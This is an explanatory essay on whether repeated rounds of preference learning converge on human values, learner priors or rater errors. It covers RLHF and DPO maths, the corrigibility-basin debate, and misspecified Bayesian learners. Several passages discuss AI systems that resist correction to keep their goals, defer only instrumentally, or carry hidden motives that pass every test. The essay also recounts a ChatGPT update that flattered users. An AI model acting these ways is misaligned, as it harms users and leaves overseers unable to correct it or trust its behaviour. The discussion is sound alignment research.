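# Do repeated rounds of preference learning converge on human values or on the learner's biases?

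## What a round of preference learning is, and where a series of rounds can end

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from the choices, comparisons, ratings and corrections they give. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good result, as with a summary or a piece of advice. They usually repeat the process in rounds. In each round, they collect people's judgments, train a system on them and deploy it. The next round starts with judgments of the newly trained system's output.

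One view of a long series of rounds is that a system that starts out roughly right and defers to people's corrections will shrink its remaining errors with each round. The other is that the learner's built-in assumptions can shape the result further in every round, until they account for most of it.

Suppose a company retrains an assistant every month, using clicks from users who are sometimes shown two answers side by side and asked to pick the one they like better. In March the assistant writes somewhat longer answers than in February, because users clicked on the longer ones. In April the answers grow again. By autumn their length and the average rating have stopped changing. The assistant may have reached the length that serves its users. Users may also be clicking on long answers because these look thorough, with few people reading to the end. The training method may favour length for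 reasons unrelated to the clicks. Or February's model may have written so few short answers that users rarely had the chance to pick one.

Such a loop can run more often than once a month. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating an early Anthropic assistant roughly once a week with new comparisons from crowdworkers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a loop that can turn users' responses into a new version of a coding model every five hours.

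### From clicks to a trained model

Most of these systems rely on a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgments to score outputs. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Nobody ever tells it the right number, since the users only said which of two answers they liked better. The Bradley–Terry formula bridges the gap. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

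$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Training starts from the choices people made and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both answers would not change the clicks it predicts. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show that both answers were bad. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the chosen answer is often only the better of those on offer and need not be correct. The formula also does not represent disagreement between people. If 73% of users firmly want A and 27% firmly want B, it gives A a one-point lead, the same as if every user mildly preferred A and clicked a little erratically.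 The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex process, useful because it makes training simple.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train a language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual three phases. First, engineers fine-tune a language model on good example answers. Second, they have it write pairs of answers, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the version it started from, because the reward model is only reliable for answers like the ones it learned from.

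If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting version gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of this last phase is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting version gives a long answer 80% of the time and a short one 20%, and the reward model scores the short answer one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the share of short answers rises to about 40%. With the penalty halved, it rises to 65%. Under the stronger penalty, the long answer remains more common despite its lower score, only because the starting version favored it.

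Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the question alone. Since Bradley–Terry compares two answers to one question, that extra term cancels, and the chance that people choose A becomes

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

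Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the steps are largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. DPO is simpler than training a reward model first, but it makes the same assumption about how people choose.

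### What the learner adds to the data

Suppose the longer answer in the company's data was nearly always the more accurate one too. The clicks then fit a preference for accuracy and a preference for length equally well. Which preference the reward model learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well. This bias may come from the learning algorithm, limits on memory, or earlier training on other material. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) point out in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that every learning algorithm has an inductive bias and could not succeed without one, so having one is not in itself a defect.

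The bias of a learner that reasons in probabilities is its prior, the probability it assigns to each hypothesis before it sees any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is how probable the hypothesis makes the data, and then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

Suppose a learner assigns an 80% probability to the hypothesis that a user wants brief answers and 20% to the hypothesis that she wants thorough ones. It also assigns a 90% chance that she will click on the longer answer if she wants thoroughness, and a 30% chance if she wants brevity. She clicks on the longer answer. The products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for thoroughness and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for brevity, so the posterior for thoroughness is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. The learner still favours brevity, which is wrong if she wants thoroughness. A second click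 on the longer answer raises the posterior to 69%. Griffiths and Kalish suggest reading a prior this way, as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. In this example, the learner needs two clicks to favour thoroughness. It would need five if the prior favoured brevity by 99 to 1, and no number of clicks would be enough if the prior gave thoroughness zero probability.

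### What repetition does

Applying one rule repeatedly can lead to a fixed point, a state that another round leaves unchanged. If you enter 50 on a pocket calculator and keep pressing the square-root key, the display shows 7.07, 2.66, 1.63 and eventually 1, where it stays. Every positive number leads to 1, so the positive numbers form its basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the process moves to that fixed point. With the squaring key, a small difference in the starting number can change the outcome. Starting from 0.99, the display shrinks towards 0, and from 1.01 it grows until it exceeds the calculator's range.

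Training involves chance, so a series of models may never settle on one state, but the share of time it spends in each state can settle. Suppose an assistant is retrained every month. If it is brief, it has a 30% chance of becoming long-winded, and if it is long-winded, it has a 10% chance of becoming brief. In the long run it will be long-winded three months out of four, however it started. Mathematicians call these long-run shares a stationary distribution, which is the counterpart of a fixed point for a random process. But if neither style can ever change into the other, the assistant keeps the style it had in the first month. Griffiths and Kalish use the term "sink" for a state that a process enters and never leaves. If there are several sinks, the starting state affects which one the process ends up in.

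### Three kinds of round

The rule's effect on the assistant depends on what enters the loop each time, and people use "round" to mean quite different things.

In a fresh-judgment round, people judge the latest model's outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe the steps in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The current model writes pairs of answers, evaluators choose between them, and engineers train a new reward model on the choices and optimise the language model against it. They go back to the evaluators because an optimised model writes answers unlike those the old reward model learned from, so the old scores become unreliable. The engineers must also decide whether to keep the earlier comparisons, and whether to restart from the original fine-tuned model or continue from the latest one. The RLHF formula shows how much the starting model matters. In the example with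 80% long answers, suppose the reward model comes out the same every time and $\beta = 1$. If each round restarts from the original model, the share of short answers stays at about 40%. If each round continues from the previous model and measures the penalty from there, the share rises from 40% to 65% to 83%, and the original tendency towards long answers fades.

In a copying round, a model trains on its predecessor's outputs and nobody judges them. A series of copying rounds is a form of iterated learning, which researchers first studied as a model of how languages change between generations. Each learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses the hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. The company would be running a copying round if it stopped collecting clicks and trained June's assistant on May's answers. It would get no new information about what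 users want. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under certain conditions, a chain of such rounds ends up reflecting only the learners' prior.

A selection round lies between these. The model again trains on earlier outputs, but only after an evaluator has discarded some of them. The common version is called rejection sampling. As Lambert describes it, the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each question, a reward model ranks them, and engineers fine-tune the model on the best. The evaluator could also be a person or a program that checks the answer. Selection adds outside information, but the evaluator can only choose among answers the model wrote.

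Actual training mixes the three. A company that fits one reward model to its users' clicks and reuses it for a year is judging new answers by last year's clicks, which is closer to selection than to fresh judgment. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO now contain a strong AI model's judgments instead of people's.

### Values and judgments

Human judgments are the choices, ratings and corrections that people give, mistakes included. Human values, as used here, are what people would endorse with adequate information and time to reflect. The data contain only judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists influences on these judgments, such as the raters' instructions and time pressure, and warns that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Bai and colleagues did not define "helpful" or "harmless" for their crowdworkers and mostly let them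 interpret the words as they saw fit, so a model trained on such data is optimized for what those workers chose.

The difference became apparent in April 2025, when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signals for a ChatGPT update. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within three days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blamed a combination of changes and acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The clicks were real judgments, but few of the users would, on reflection, have wanted an assistant that encouraged their rash decisions.

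There may be no single, fixed set of human values to converge on. Lambert reports that philosophers have stressed that preferences change over time, and that some behavioural economists argue preferences exist only as a device for summarising habits, norms and duties. Even if each person's preferences were stable, combining them would be a problem, because theorems in social choice theory show that no method of doing so meets every reasonable standard of fairness at once. "Human values" may therefore refer to a range of acceptable outcomes, or to something that changes over time. Values are still distinct from judgments, however. A person who clicked on a false answer because it sounded confident made a mistake by her own standards, even if those standards are otherwise unsettled.

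### Four places to end

A series of rounds can end near human values. It can end at the evaluator's judgments, including their errors, as when the assistant settles on long answers because they look thorough. It can end at the learner's prior, with answers of the length that the training method favours anyway. Or it can end somewhere that depends on where it happened to start, as when February's long-winded model never produces the short answer that users would have chosen. These outcomes can overlap, since careful evaluators judge much as they would on reflection, and the learner's prior may happen to favour what people value.

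A series of rounds has converged when another round changes little. Convergence doesn't show that the result is right. The assistant's steady rating doesn't show this either, because it comes from the same users whose clicks trained the model. If those users are biased toward long answers, an assistant that exploits the bias will score well.

Running the series again with one ingredient changed helps show what determined the end point. If the series starts from a terse model and ends with short answers this time, the first result depended on the starting model. When a different kind of learner is trained on the same clicks, any shift in the end point comes from the learner's bias, and when the evaluators are different, a shift comes from their judgments. There is no direct test for human values, because no one has a record of what people would endorse after full reflection. The nearest substitute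 is to give some evaluators more time and checked facts, and see whether they still choose what the assistant has learned to write.

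## The argument that a deferential system corrects its own errors

The hopeful view of repeated learning owes much to a June 2017 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF. Christiano argued that a system can start with an imperfect picture of what people want. If the picture is good enough that the system accepts correction and helps people correct it, he expected the remaining errors to shrink. Researchers call such a system corrigible, or deferential. In Christiano's broad sense of the word, a corrigible system does much more than obey an off-switch. It is also honest with its overseer, the person or group whose corrections it accepts, and helps the overseer find out what is wrong with it.

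The argument depends on what a system does when it helps build its successor. Suppose the company has its assistant, with its mistaken preference for long answers, write the example answers and rating instructions for next month's model. An assistant that passes on its preferences will write long examples and tell the raters to reward thoroughness. Its successor inherits the mistake and picks up new ones if the copying is imperfect.

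A deferential assistant may have the same mistaken taste, but even if it understands the company only roughly, it knows that the company wants it to understand better. Similarly, a new secretary may not know how her employer likes letters to be written, but still know that he wants her to find out. So the assistant writes examples of several lengths, suggests asking readers whether they read to the end, and reports that it is unsure about length. The successor it helps to train can then turn out better than the assistant itself.

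Many rough pictures include that one fact, so many starting points should lead to the same place. This is why Christiano wrote of a basin of attraction around corrigibility. He compared the usual fear about AI to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and thought a better comparison was walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the walls turn small missteps back. He had in mind both AI systems that design other AI systems and systems that developers build by combining weaker ones. Values might drift at each stage, but a new system that still defers will keep working to correct the drift.

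Christiano did not number his premises, but the argument needs four:

1. A rough model of the overseer is enough to predict that the overseer wants a better one.
2. The system acts on that prediction instead of protecting the values it has now.
3. The system and its overseer find and fix errors faster than new ones arise.
4. The corrections move the system towards the overseer's values.

He acknowledged that the ravine was a simplification. Some changes that look small would still push a system out of it, he wrote, so developers have to build systems in which the likely changes are harmless. He also granted that a system which learns deference from examples may fail in situations unlike those examples, and deference learned this way does not protect against that failure.

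Christiano also thought the argument did not cover a system that defers only as a means to an end. Such a system might have long-term goals almost the same as the overseer's and accept corrections because it calculates that doing so serves its own goals. Where the goals differ, it calculates that a correction would work against its own, so it has a reason to resist. It ends up defending the errors that most need fixing. Christiano saw the same danger in systems that infer people's values and then pursue them, because their model of people will always be somewhat wrong. He preferred what he called act-based systems, which choose each action according to the overseer's current preferences about that action, including the preference that the system stay correctable or switch off.

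### What a rough picture can predict

Even a simple model of people can predict that they want a machine to stop when they press the stop button, and that they dislike being lied to. Christiano considered a system that chooses actions by predicting how an overseer would answer if asked how happy she would be with each one. If the system is considering an action because it would mislead her, it should easily predict that she would object.

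Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, suggested that predicting people's objections seems easy only to humans. Christiano replied that judging whether a described plan misleads someone is easier than inventing the plan. A system clever enough to deceive should therefore have no trouble predicting the objection, and more capable systems should predict it more reliably.

This works well for an overseer who is shown a description of the plan. Most preference data come from people who are shown much less. The users who rewarded ChatGPT's flattery saw only the answers, not what had produced them, and a system that predicted their clicks accurately would predict that they approve of flattery. So a rough model of people may be enough to predict what they would object to if they understood it, but training still rewards the system for what they fail to notice.

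Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees with Christiano on this point. In *0. CAST* (2024), he argues that nobody should expect corrigibility to emerge by itself from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He proposes training for corrigibility directly, as the system's only basic goal, an approach he calls "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST).

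### Whether the system acts on the prediction

A system could predict perfectly that its overseer wants to change it, and resist the change for that reason. A system has some reason to keep almost any goal it has, since a successor that pursues something else will do less to achieve that goal.

Roger Dearnaley's *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* illustrates the difficulty with a system that must decide whether to replace its way of making decisions. The system will always reject the replacement if it judges by its current standard, and always accept it if it judges by the replacement's standard. Neither result shows which of the two is closer to what people want. To find out, the system has to treat the question as a factual one and gather evidence about people.

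Dearnaley thinks convergence requires three things. The system must be willing to make revisions. The revisions must aim at what people want, so the system must already care about this to some extent. And the revisions must make net progress without ever leaving the basin of attraction.

Dearnaley then gives, in more than twenty steps, the reasoning that he thinks would lead a capable AI to cooperate. In outline, the AI has limited knowledge and computing power, so it makes mistakes. Its builders are limited too, so they probably made mistakes in building it, especially if it is among the first of its kind. Anything that somebody builds gets its purpose from the builder, so any gap between what the AI pursues and what its builders would have wanted, had they known more, is a defect that the AI should help to repair. Since a botched repair could be very dangerous, the AI should also accept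 being shut down and refuse any revision that would make it lose sight of this reasoning.

The argument depends mostly on the step about purpose. Dearnaley defends it in an earlier essay, *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, where he calls misalignment in a constructed agent a design flaw that ought to be corrected, as in any other constructed object. This is surely right by the company's standards, and by those standards an assistant that favours long answers for their own sake is defective. But the assistant will act on that judgment only if it already gives weight to the company's standards. Dearnaley accepts this. He places an AI with no interest in what people want outside the basin, and he suspects that a model trained simply on large amounts of human writing would pick up human self-interest and start outside it by default. His reasoning may help to show how wide the basin is for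 a system that already cares about people's wishes, but it does not make an indifferent system care about them.

Harms tries to avoid this problem by choosing a goal that gives the system no reason to resist changes to it. A system built to make mostly paperclips and some staples has reason to keep both aims, and will not become a pure paperclip maker just because its designers want it to. Correctability is unusual because a system that largely has it will let people change it, including to make it more correctable. Harms also wants no other basic goals, because each extra one, even a good one such as avoiding harm, brings back a reason to resist being changed.

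Even in 2024, Harms described a force in the opposite direction. Accepting interference conflicts with habits that help with almost any other task, so a nearly corrigible system might learn to be less corrigible over time. He did not know which force would be stronger in practice.

In November 2025 Harms went further and withdrew his support for the basin metaphor, partly because of conversations with Jeremy Gillen, whose own objection is described below. He now thinks the metaphor conflates closeness in behaviour with closeness in design. A system may behave almost as a fully correctable one would, yet have a very different internal design. If current neural networks could get close to full correctability but never reach it, the last improvement would require a new kind of system, and a change that large could just as easily make things worse.

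He also gave up his mathematical definition of the target. It measured an overseer's power as one expected outcome minus a baseline, which was the expected outcome when people act on their actual values. A system could therefore raise its score by making the baseline worse, even though the baseline described the situation it would face in use. None of the researchers who read the work had pointed this out. The episode does not refute the informal idea, but it makes it hard to be confident that anyone has a precise definition of the target a nearly corrigible system is supposed to be near.

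Essentially nobody had tested Harms's proposal, with either benchmarks or training runs, according to the notes to Robert Wiblin's October 2025 interview with him. A later section covers the separate evidence on whether current AI systems help to correct their successors.

### How fast the errors shrink

Even a willing system converges only if it and its overseer correct errors faster than training creates them. A simple recursion makes the condition precise. Let $e_t$ be the system's error after round $t$, let $c$ be the share of the error that each round corrects, and let $d$ be the new error that each round adds, for instance through misread data or tasks the system has not met before. Then

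$$e_{t+1} = (1-c)\,e_t + d.$$

The error stops changing when the amount corrected, $c\,e$, equals the amount added, $d$. That happens at

$$e^{*} = \frac{d}{c}.$$

The size of the error depends heavily on $c$, the fraction of it that each round corrects. Suppose the error starts at 20 and each round adds 2. These numbers are invented, and real errors do not all lie on one scale. If each round corrects half of the error, it falls to 12, then 8, and eventually levels off at 4. If each round corrects only 2%, the first round removes 0.4 and adds 2, so the error rises. It reaches about 60 after 34 rounds and eventually levels off at 100. If $c$ is zero, the error grows by 2 every round without limit.

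The system in the second case does correct itself. In every round, it reports real faults and engineers fix them, yet it still gets worse. Examples of a system helping with its own correction therefore cannot establish that a series of rounds converges. That also requires some idea of how quickly new errors come in.

When $c$ is a half, the starting error doesn't affect where the system settles. A system that starts at 1,000 also settles at 4, though it takes a little longer. The basin of attraction includes every starting point because the equation assumes that $c$ is the same everywhere. Christiano makes the weaker claim that a system has to start close enough to be corrigible. In these terms, $c$ is well above zero inside some region and may drop to zero outside it, where the system stops cooperating. The equation doesn't determine how large that region is.

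Correction also cannot remove the error completely unless $d$ is zero. At best, it keeps the system near its target.

### When the tests stop finding faults

The share corrected may also fall as the work goes on, because engineers fix the easy faults first. Jeremy Gillen bases his objection on this in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He agrees that engineers working with a cooperative system would quickly deal with every problem they could detect. He expects progress to stop at that point, with the most serious problems still in place, because it depends on the engineers' ability to see what is wrong and work out a fix that lasts.

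Gillen compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship when you can test it only on a lake. You will soon find the leaks and excess drag, but you also have to promise your customer that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. No lake test produces those stresses, so you need a theory of waves, salt and ageing metal to work out how much stronger each part must be. If you had only made changes until the visible problems stopped, you would have no grounds for the promise.

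At first, an AI system has little control over anything and has learned little since its training. By the time it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does, it faces conditions unlike those it was trained and tested in. Engineers call this change a distribution shift.

Gillen thinks machine learning is particularly poorly suited to preparing for one. The easiest way to get rid of bad behaviour is to collect examples of it and train against them. The behaviour goes away, but the test results don't show whether the training removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test.

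He illustrates the hidden faults with human psychology. A person can have an ambition she doesn't notice until her circumstances improve and put it within reach. Someone may give up habits that please his parents and teachers once he examines them and decides he does not endorse them. Someone who behaves well by imagining what a mentor would think may stop doing so once she believes she knows more than the mentor. None of these people was lying beforehand, and questioning them would not have revealed the problem.

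The recursion can include this distinction if the error is split into visible and hidden parts. Suppose each round adds 1.5 points of error that tests can reveal and half a point that they cannot, and engineers correct half of the visible error each time. The visible error settles at 3 points, so the test results level off, while the hidden error reaches 20 points after 40 rounds. Error can also persist without hidden faults if the remaining faults get harder to find. If the first round corrects half of the error, the next a quarter of what remains, the next an eighth, and so on, about 29% of the original error is never corrected, even if no new errors arise.

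The basin argument seemed to have an advantage over ordinary engineering because a deferential system ought to be able to help its developers correct it. Gillen grants that a system which wants to satisfy its developers should warn them about a flaw it knows of. But he points out that for most of the important shifts, the system is guessing about conditions it has not met, just as the researchers are. He also doesn't expect much from reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, because a desire the system has not yet discovered will not appear there, and a capable system may be able to consider the effect of writing a thought down before it writes it.

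One commenter argued that there should be a middle ground, and that a system would be most useful just as conditions began to change, when it could notice the first signs of trouble and was still inclined to report them. Gillen agreed that this could happen, and that it fits one of his own examples, in which a system might gradually come to think that it knows more than its overseer and say so while it still defers. He thought most of the other cases were more abrupt. For example, someone who stops endorsing a habit usually does so at once, rather than spending weeks in doubt while still following it.

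The commenter answered that people often take years to change a habit after they have stopped endorsing it, and that people who lose their religion commonly do so in stages, with suspicions long before the final break. Gillen accepted the comparison. Human developers would be like a pastor who tries to notice the loss of faith and reverse it, which sometimes works. He ended with the more modest claim that a system can go from sound deference to none in many messy ways, some of them hard to spot even from the inside. That leaves a real possibility that a system would raise the alarm in time. How likely this is depends on whether motives in AI systems change suddenly or gradually, and analogies with people cannot settle that.

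The same commenter wondered whether the objection assumed that the system had no real disposition to defer. Gillen replied that this was closer to a conclusion, because many different internal motives would produce the same good behaviour in every available test, and only some of them amount to lasting deference. The learner's inductive bias would decide between them, as it did with the clicks that fitted accuracy and length equally well. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether training tends to favour real deference over its imitations. Harms is hopeful mainly because he thinks corrigibility is a simple concept, which should make it relatively easy to train. But he expects present methods to reproduce it fairly well only in familiar settings, and Gillen is worried about unfamiliar ones.

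Dearnaley objected in the same discussion that safety engineers in every field have to reason beyond their tests, which they do by extending the tests a little at a time. Once the ship has done well on the lake, they take it out to sea for half an hour on a calm day and then study the readings. He also expects a capable AI to do more and more of the correcting itself, so $c$ in the recursion would rise with the system's ability, whereas Gillen has it falling. Gillen answered that he had never thought the problem was a lack of labour. He is concerned about faults that the system would see no reason to remove even after examining itself, and a more able system could leave those in place.

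Another reader responded to Gillen's example of bolts that rust for ten years and are then hit by a storm. Engineers can put copies of the joints in warm seawater, which speeds up the corrosion, and measure their strength after a month. This is a good reply, and it also shows what Gillen is asking for, because the test works because engineers know that rust weakens bolts and that warmth makes them rust faster. Nobody has a comparable account of how ten research projects change an AI system's motives, so nobody knows how to reproduce those changes in a month.

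Gillen concludes that the iterative route is almost certain to fail, which is a much stronger claim than his argument supports. He reached it by imagining designs for an AI, listing flaws that would escape every test, and forming what he calls a gut-level estimate. He admits that searching for flaws may turn up many far-fetched ones and exaggerate the risk, though he also sees an opposite bias towards trusting that the intended design will work. Passing every test does seem to be weak evidence about conditions the tests cannot reproduce. The danger depends on how different the ocean is from the lake. If they are much alike, building the ship twice as strong as the lake requires might be enough.

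### Whose values the corrections approach

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, asks whether a system that came to match its overseer exactly would be safe. The overseer's preferences may be a distorted version of their real values. An overseer may give too much weight to the ideology of the day. People may also be bad at noticing that their values need work, because many powerful people prefer advisers who agree with them and many communities give status to those who sound certain about morality. And everyone is likely to make innocent mistakes in situations that nobody has faced before, such as dealing with messages that an AI has optimised to persuade.

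Given the earlier distinction between judgments and values, the objection is that correction only brings the system closer to the overseer's judgments. Suppose the system ends 4 points from those judgments, and the judgments are 30 points from the overseer's values. The system is then between 26 and 34 points from the values. Better correction can reduce the 4 points to zero, but the system will still be 30 points from the values.

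Wei Dai concludes that the argument needs a second basin, around the overseer's true values, so that people and AI together drift towards those values from a distorted start. This is a problem for Christiano. Corrigibility was attractive because developers would not have to get human values exactly right, but without the second basin a corrigible system may be stuck with the overseer's mistakes. If there is a broad basin around human values, other methods can use it too, including ambitious value learning, in which a system tries to work out human values and then acts on them.

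In reply, the AI researcher Abram Demski guessed that the basin exists but is very thick in some dimensions and very thin in others. Whether people stay inside it would depend on how careful they are. He imagined a system that tries to work out values roughly as people do, and that checks its own reasoning for mistakes using its best current idea of what counts as one. People are less likely to be wrong about broad principles of learning than about particular moral questions, and sound principles can expose the errors in unsound ones. If the process starts near enough to where we are, it might remove mistakes faster than it adds them. This is the condition $c\,e > d$ again, applied to moral reasoning. Wei Dai asked how likely humanity was to be that careful when, by his generous estimate, about three people were working full time on the relevant questions.

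Another commenter argued that corrigibility prevents lock-in, in which wrong values become permanent. A value learner acts on its best guess and may make that guess permanent, while a corrigible system lets a mistaken overseer change course later. Wei Dai objected that an overseer who has no interest in hearing arguments against his beliefs can lock in his own mistakes even with a perfectly obedient system. With a value learner, he suggested, developers might at least inspect what it had learned about people's attitudes to changing their minds and act if they saw that those attitudes were unsafe.

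Wei Dai is right that the freedom to change course is not sufficient, but his objection gives no reason to think that we would be better off without it. That freedom is worth something whenever people are at all likely to use it well, and a value learner that has already acted on a wrong guess takes it away from everyone.

A third reply is that deference can keep errors from passing down a chain of systems. If each system tries only to preserve its predecessor's values, every copying error passes to all the later ones. In a chain of corrigible systems, each successor refers back to the same human overseers, so a mistake in one generation need not reach the next. This is probably the best structural argument for deference over many rounds, but it works only if the overseers stay roughly the same and the systems do not influence them. The people alive at each step could also approve every change,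 and the end result could still be one that people today would reject.

The corrections may also have no definite target. One commenter argued that a person's true values can only be identified as the values that careful reflection tends to lead to. If reflection leads to different values depending on where it starts or which arguments come first, the person's true values are to that extent undefined. On this view, Wei Dai's basin is part of what it means to have true values, and its width is an empirical question. The commenter suggested asking people about their moral views, having them reflect at length, and checking whether their views moved closer together.

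Harms and Dearnaley deal with the overseer's mistakes in opposite ways. A corrigible system in Harms's sense should warn people about what they are asking for and then do it, so he insists that it should answer only to wise representatives. He gives no guarantee that governments would choose them. Dearnaley wants the system to aim at what its creators would have wanted with more knowledge and more time to think. It should allow for the bad instructions people give when they are tired, ill or drunk, and for certain biases they share even when they are well. This brings the system closer to people's values if it judges their mistakes correctly, but it now has to decide which corrections to discount. If its model of human error is wrong, it may discount the correction that would have fixed the model. A later section examines this problem, including the argument that a system which has learned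 all it can from its overseer no longer has a reason to defer.

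## Learning from people with a wrong model of how they choose

Deference corrects errors only if the learner interprets people's corrections properly. In the case most favourable to Christiano's argument, every round brings new human choices and the system starts out willing to accept correction. Even then, the learner has to assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want. If that assumption is wrong, more rounds can make the learner more confident in a mistaken conclusion.

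### When more data lead to the truth

Suppose a woman has lunch at the same café every day and orders cake 70% of the time and salad the rest. A Bayesian learner considers two hypotheses, that she picks cake 70% of the time and that she picks it half the time. Each cake she orders multiplies the odds for the 70% hypothesis by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each salad multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. After ten typical lunches the odds have grown by a factor of 2.3, and after a hundred by about 3,700.

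As with the clicks on longer answers, a prior against the truth only delays this learner, because the truth is among its hypotheses and predicts different lunches from the alternative. If both hypotheses predicted the same lunches, the odds would never move. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem. Suppose a person's action is the only good one under her real goal, but one of two equally good ones under some other goal. An assistant that starts with even odds will raise the probability of her real goal to two-thirds after seeing the action, and no higher, even if she never makes mistakes.

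### The closest wrong hypothesis

A learner's model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses describes how the data arise. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the beliefs of a Bayesian learner with such a model end up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. If the set contains several hypotheses, the learner need not settle on any one of them.

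In the typical case there is one member, and it is the hypothesis closest to the truth by a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, define it as the average, over data from the true source, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the probability under the hypothesis. They also give examples in which the result fails without further conditions. For the café, if a hypothesis gives cake a probability of $q$, the divergence is

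$$K(q) = 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{q} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{1-q}.$$

This is the average evidence one lunch provides against the hypothesis, compared with the truth. It is zero when $q$ is 0.7 and positive otherwise.

Closeness in this sense can differ from closeness in percentage points. Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses, that she picks cake 45% of the time or 90% of the time. The 90% figure is nearer to 70%, but its divergence is 0.154, against 0.127 for the 45% figure, because it gives salad such a low probability. The difference of about 0.026 accumulates with each lunch, so a learner that starts with even odds favours the 45% hypothesis by more than 200 billion to one after 1,000 lunches. The learner is then practically certain that she usually orders salad, although she has ordered cake 700 times.

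In repeated rounds, what the system does affects the data it gets next. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) points out that Berk's result helps to describe a learner whose behaviour settles down, but cannot establish that the behaviour will settle. An assistant might adopt one false hypothesis, change what it offers people, collect data that favour a different false hypothesis, and change its offers back.

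### Cake, salad and certainty

A learner that predicts mostly salad will keep making bad predictions, which its developers could notice. The error is harder to notice when the learner predicts her lunches perfectly but is wrong about what she wants.

Suppose that, on reflection, the woman wants salad. She has been meaning to eat less sugar, but the cake is on the counter and she gives in most days. The usual assumption in preference learning is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose an option more often the more it is worth to them. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Solving it for the difference in worth, or utility, gives

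$$u_{\text{cake}} - u_{\text{salad}} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

The learner concludes that she values cake more. After 100 lunches, its 95% range for the gap is about 0.4 to 1.3, and it puts the probability that she prefers salad below one in ten thousand. After 10,000 lunches, the range narrows to 0.80–0.89.

She really chose every lunch, and nobody could predict her next order better than this learner does, because its hypothesis about her orders has zero divergence from the truth. Its only mistake is in how it infers what she wants from what she orders. More orders can't reveal that mistake, so each round of the earlier recursion corrects none of this error.

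A learner that assumes noisy rationality can still tolerate many other mistakes. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied methods that infer a reward function, a score for how much a person wants each outcome, from her behaviour. They proved that such a learner still identifies the best action, provided the person takes that action more often than any other. If the woman ordered salad 51% of the time, for whatever reasons, the learner would rank salad first, even if it misjudged how noisy her choices were. A learner that assumes people always choose the best option does not have this tolerance. In the cake example, the learner that assumes noisy rationality fails because the woman's lapses all go the same way and outnumber her good choices.

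People have many biases that could do this. In *Human irrationality* (2021), simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, so they walked to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further off. A robot that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one. Across the simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage than the differences between kinds of irrationality.

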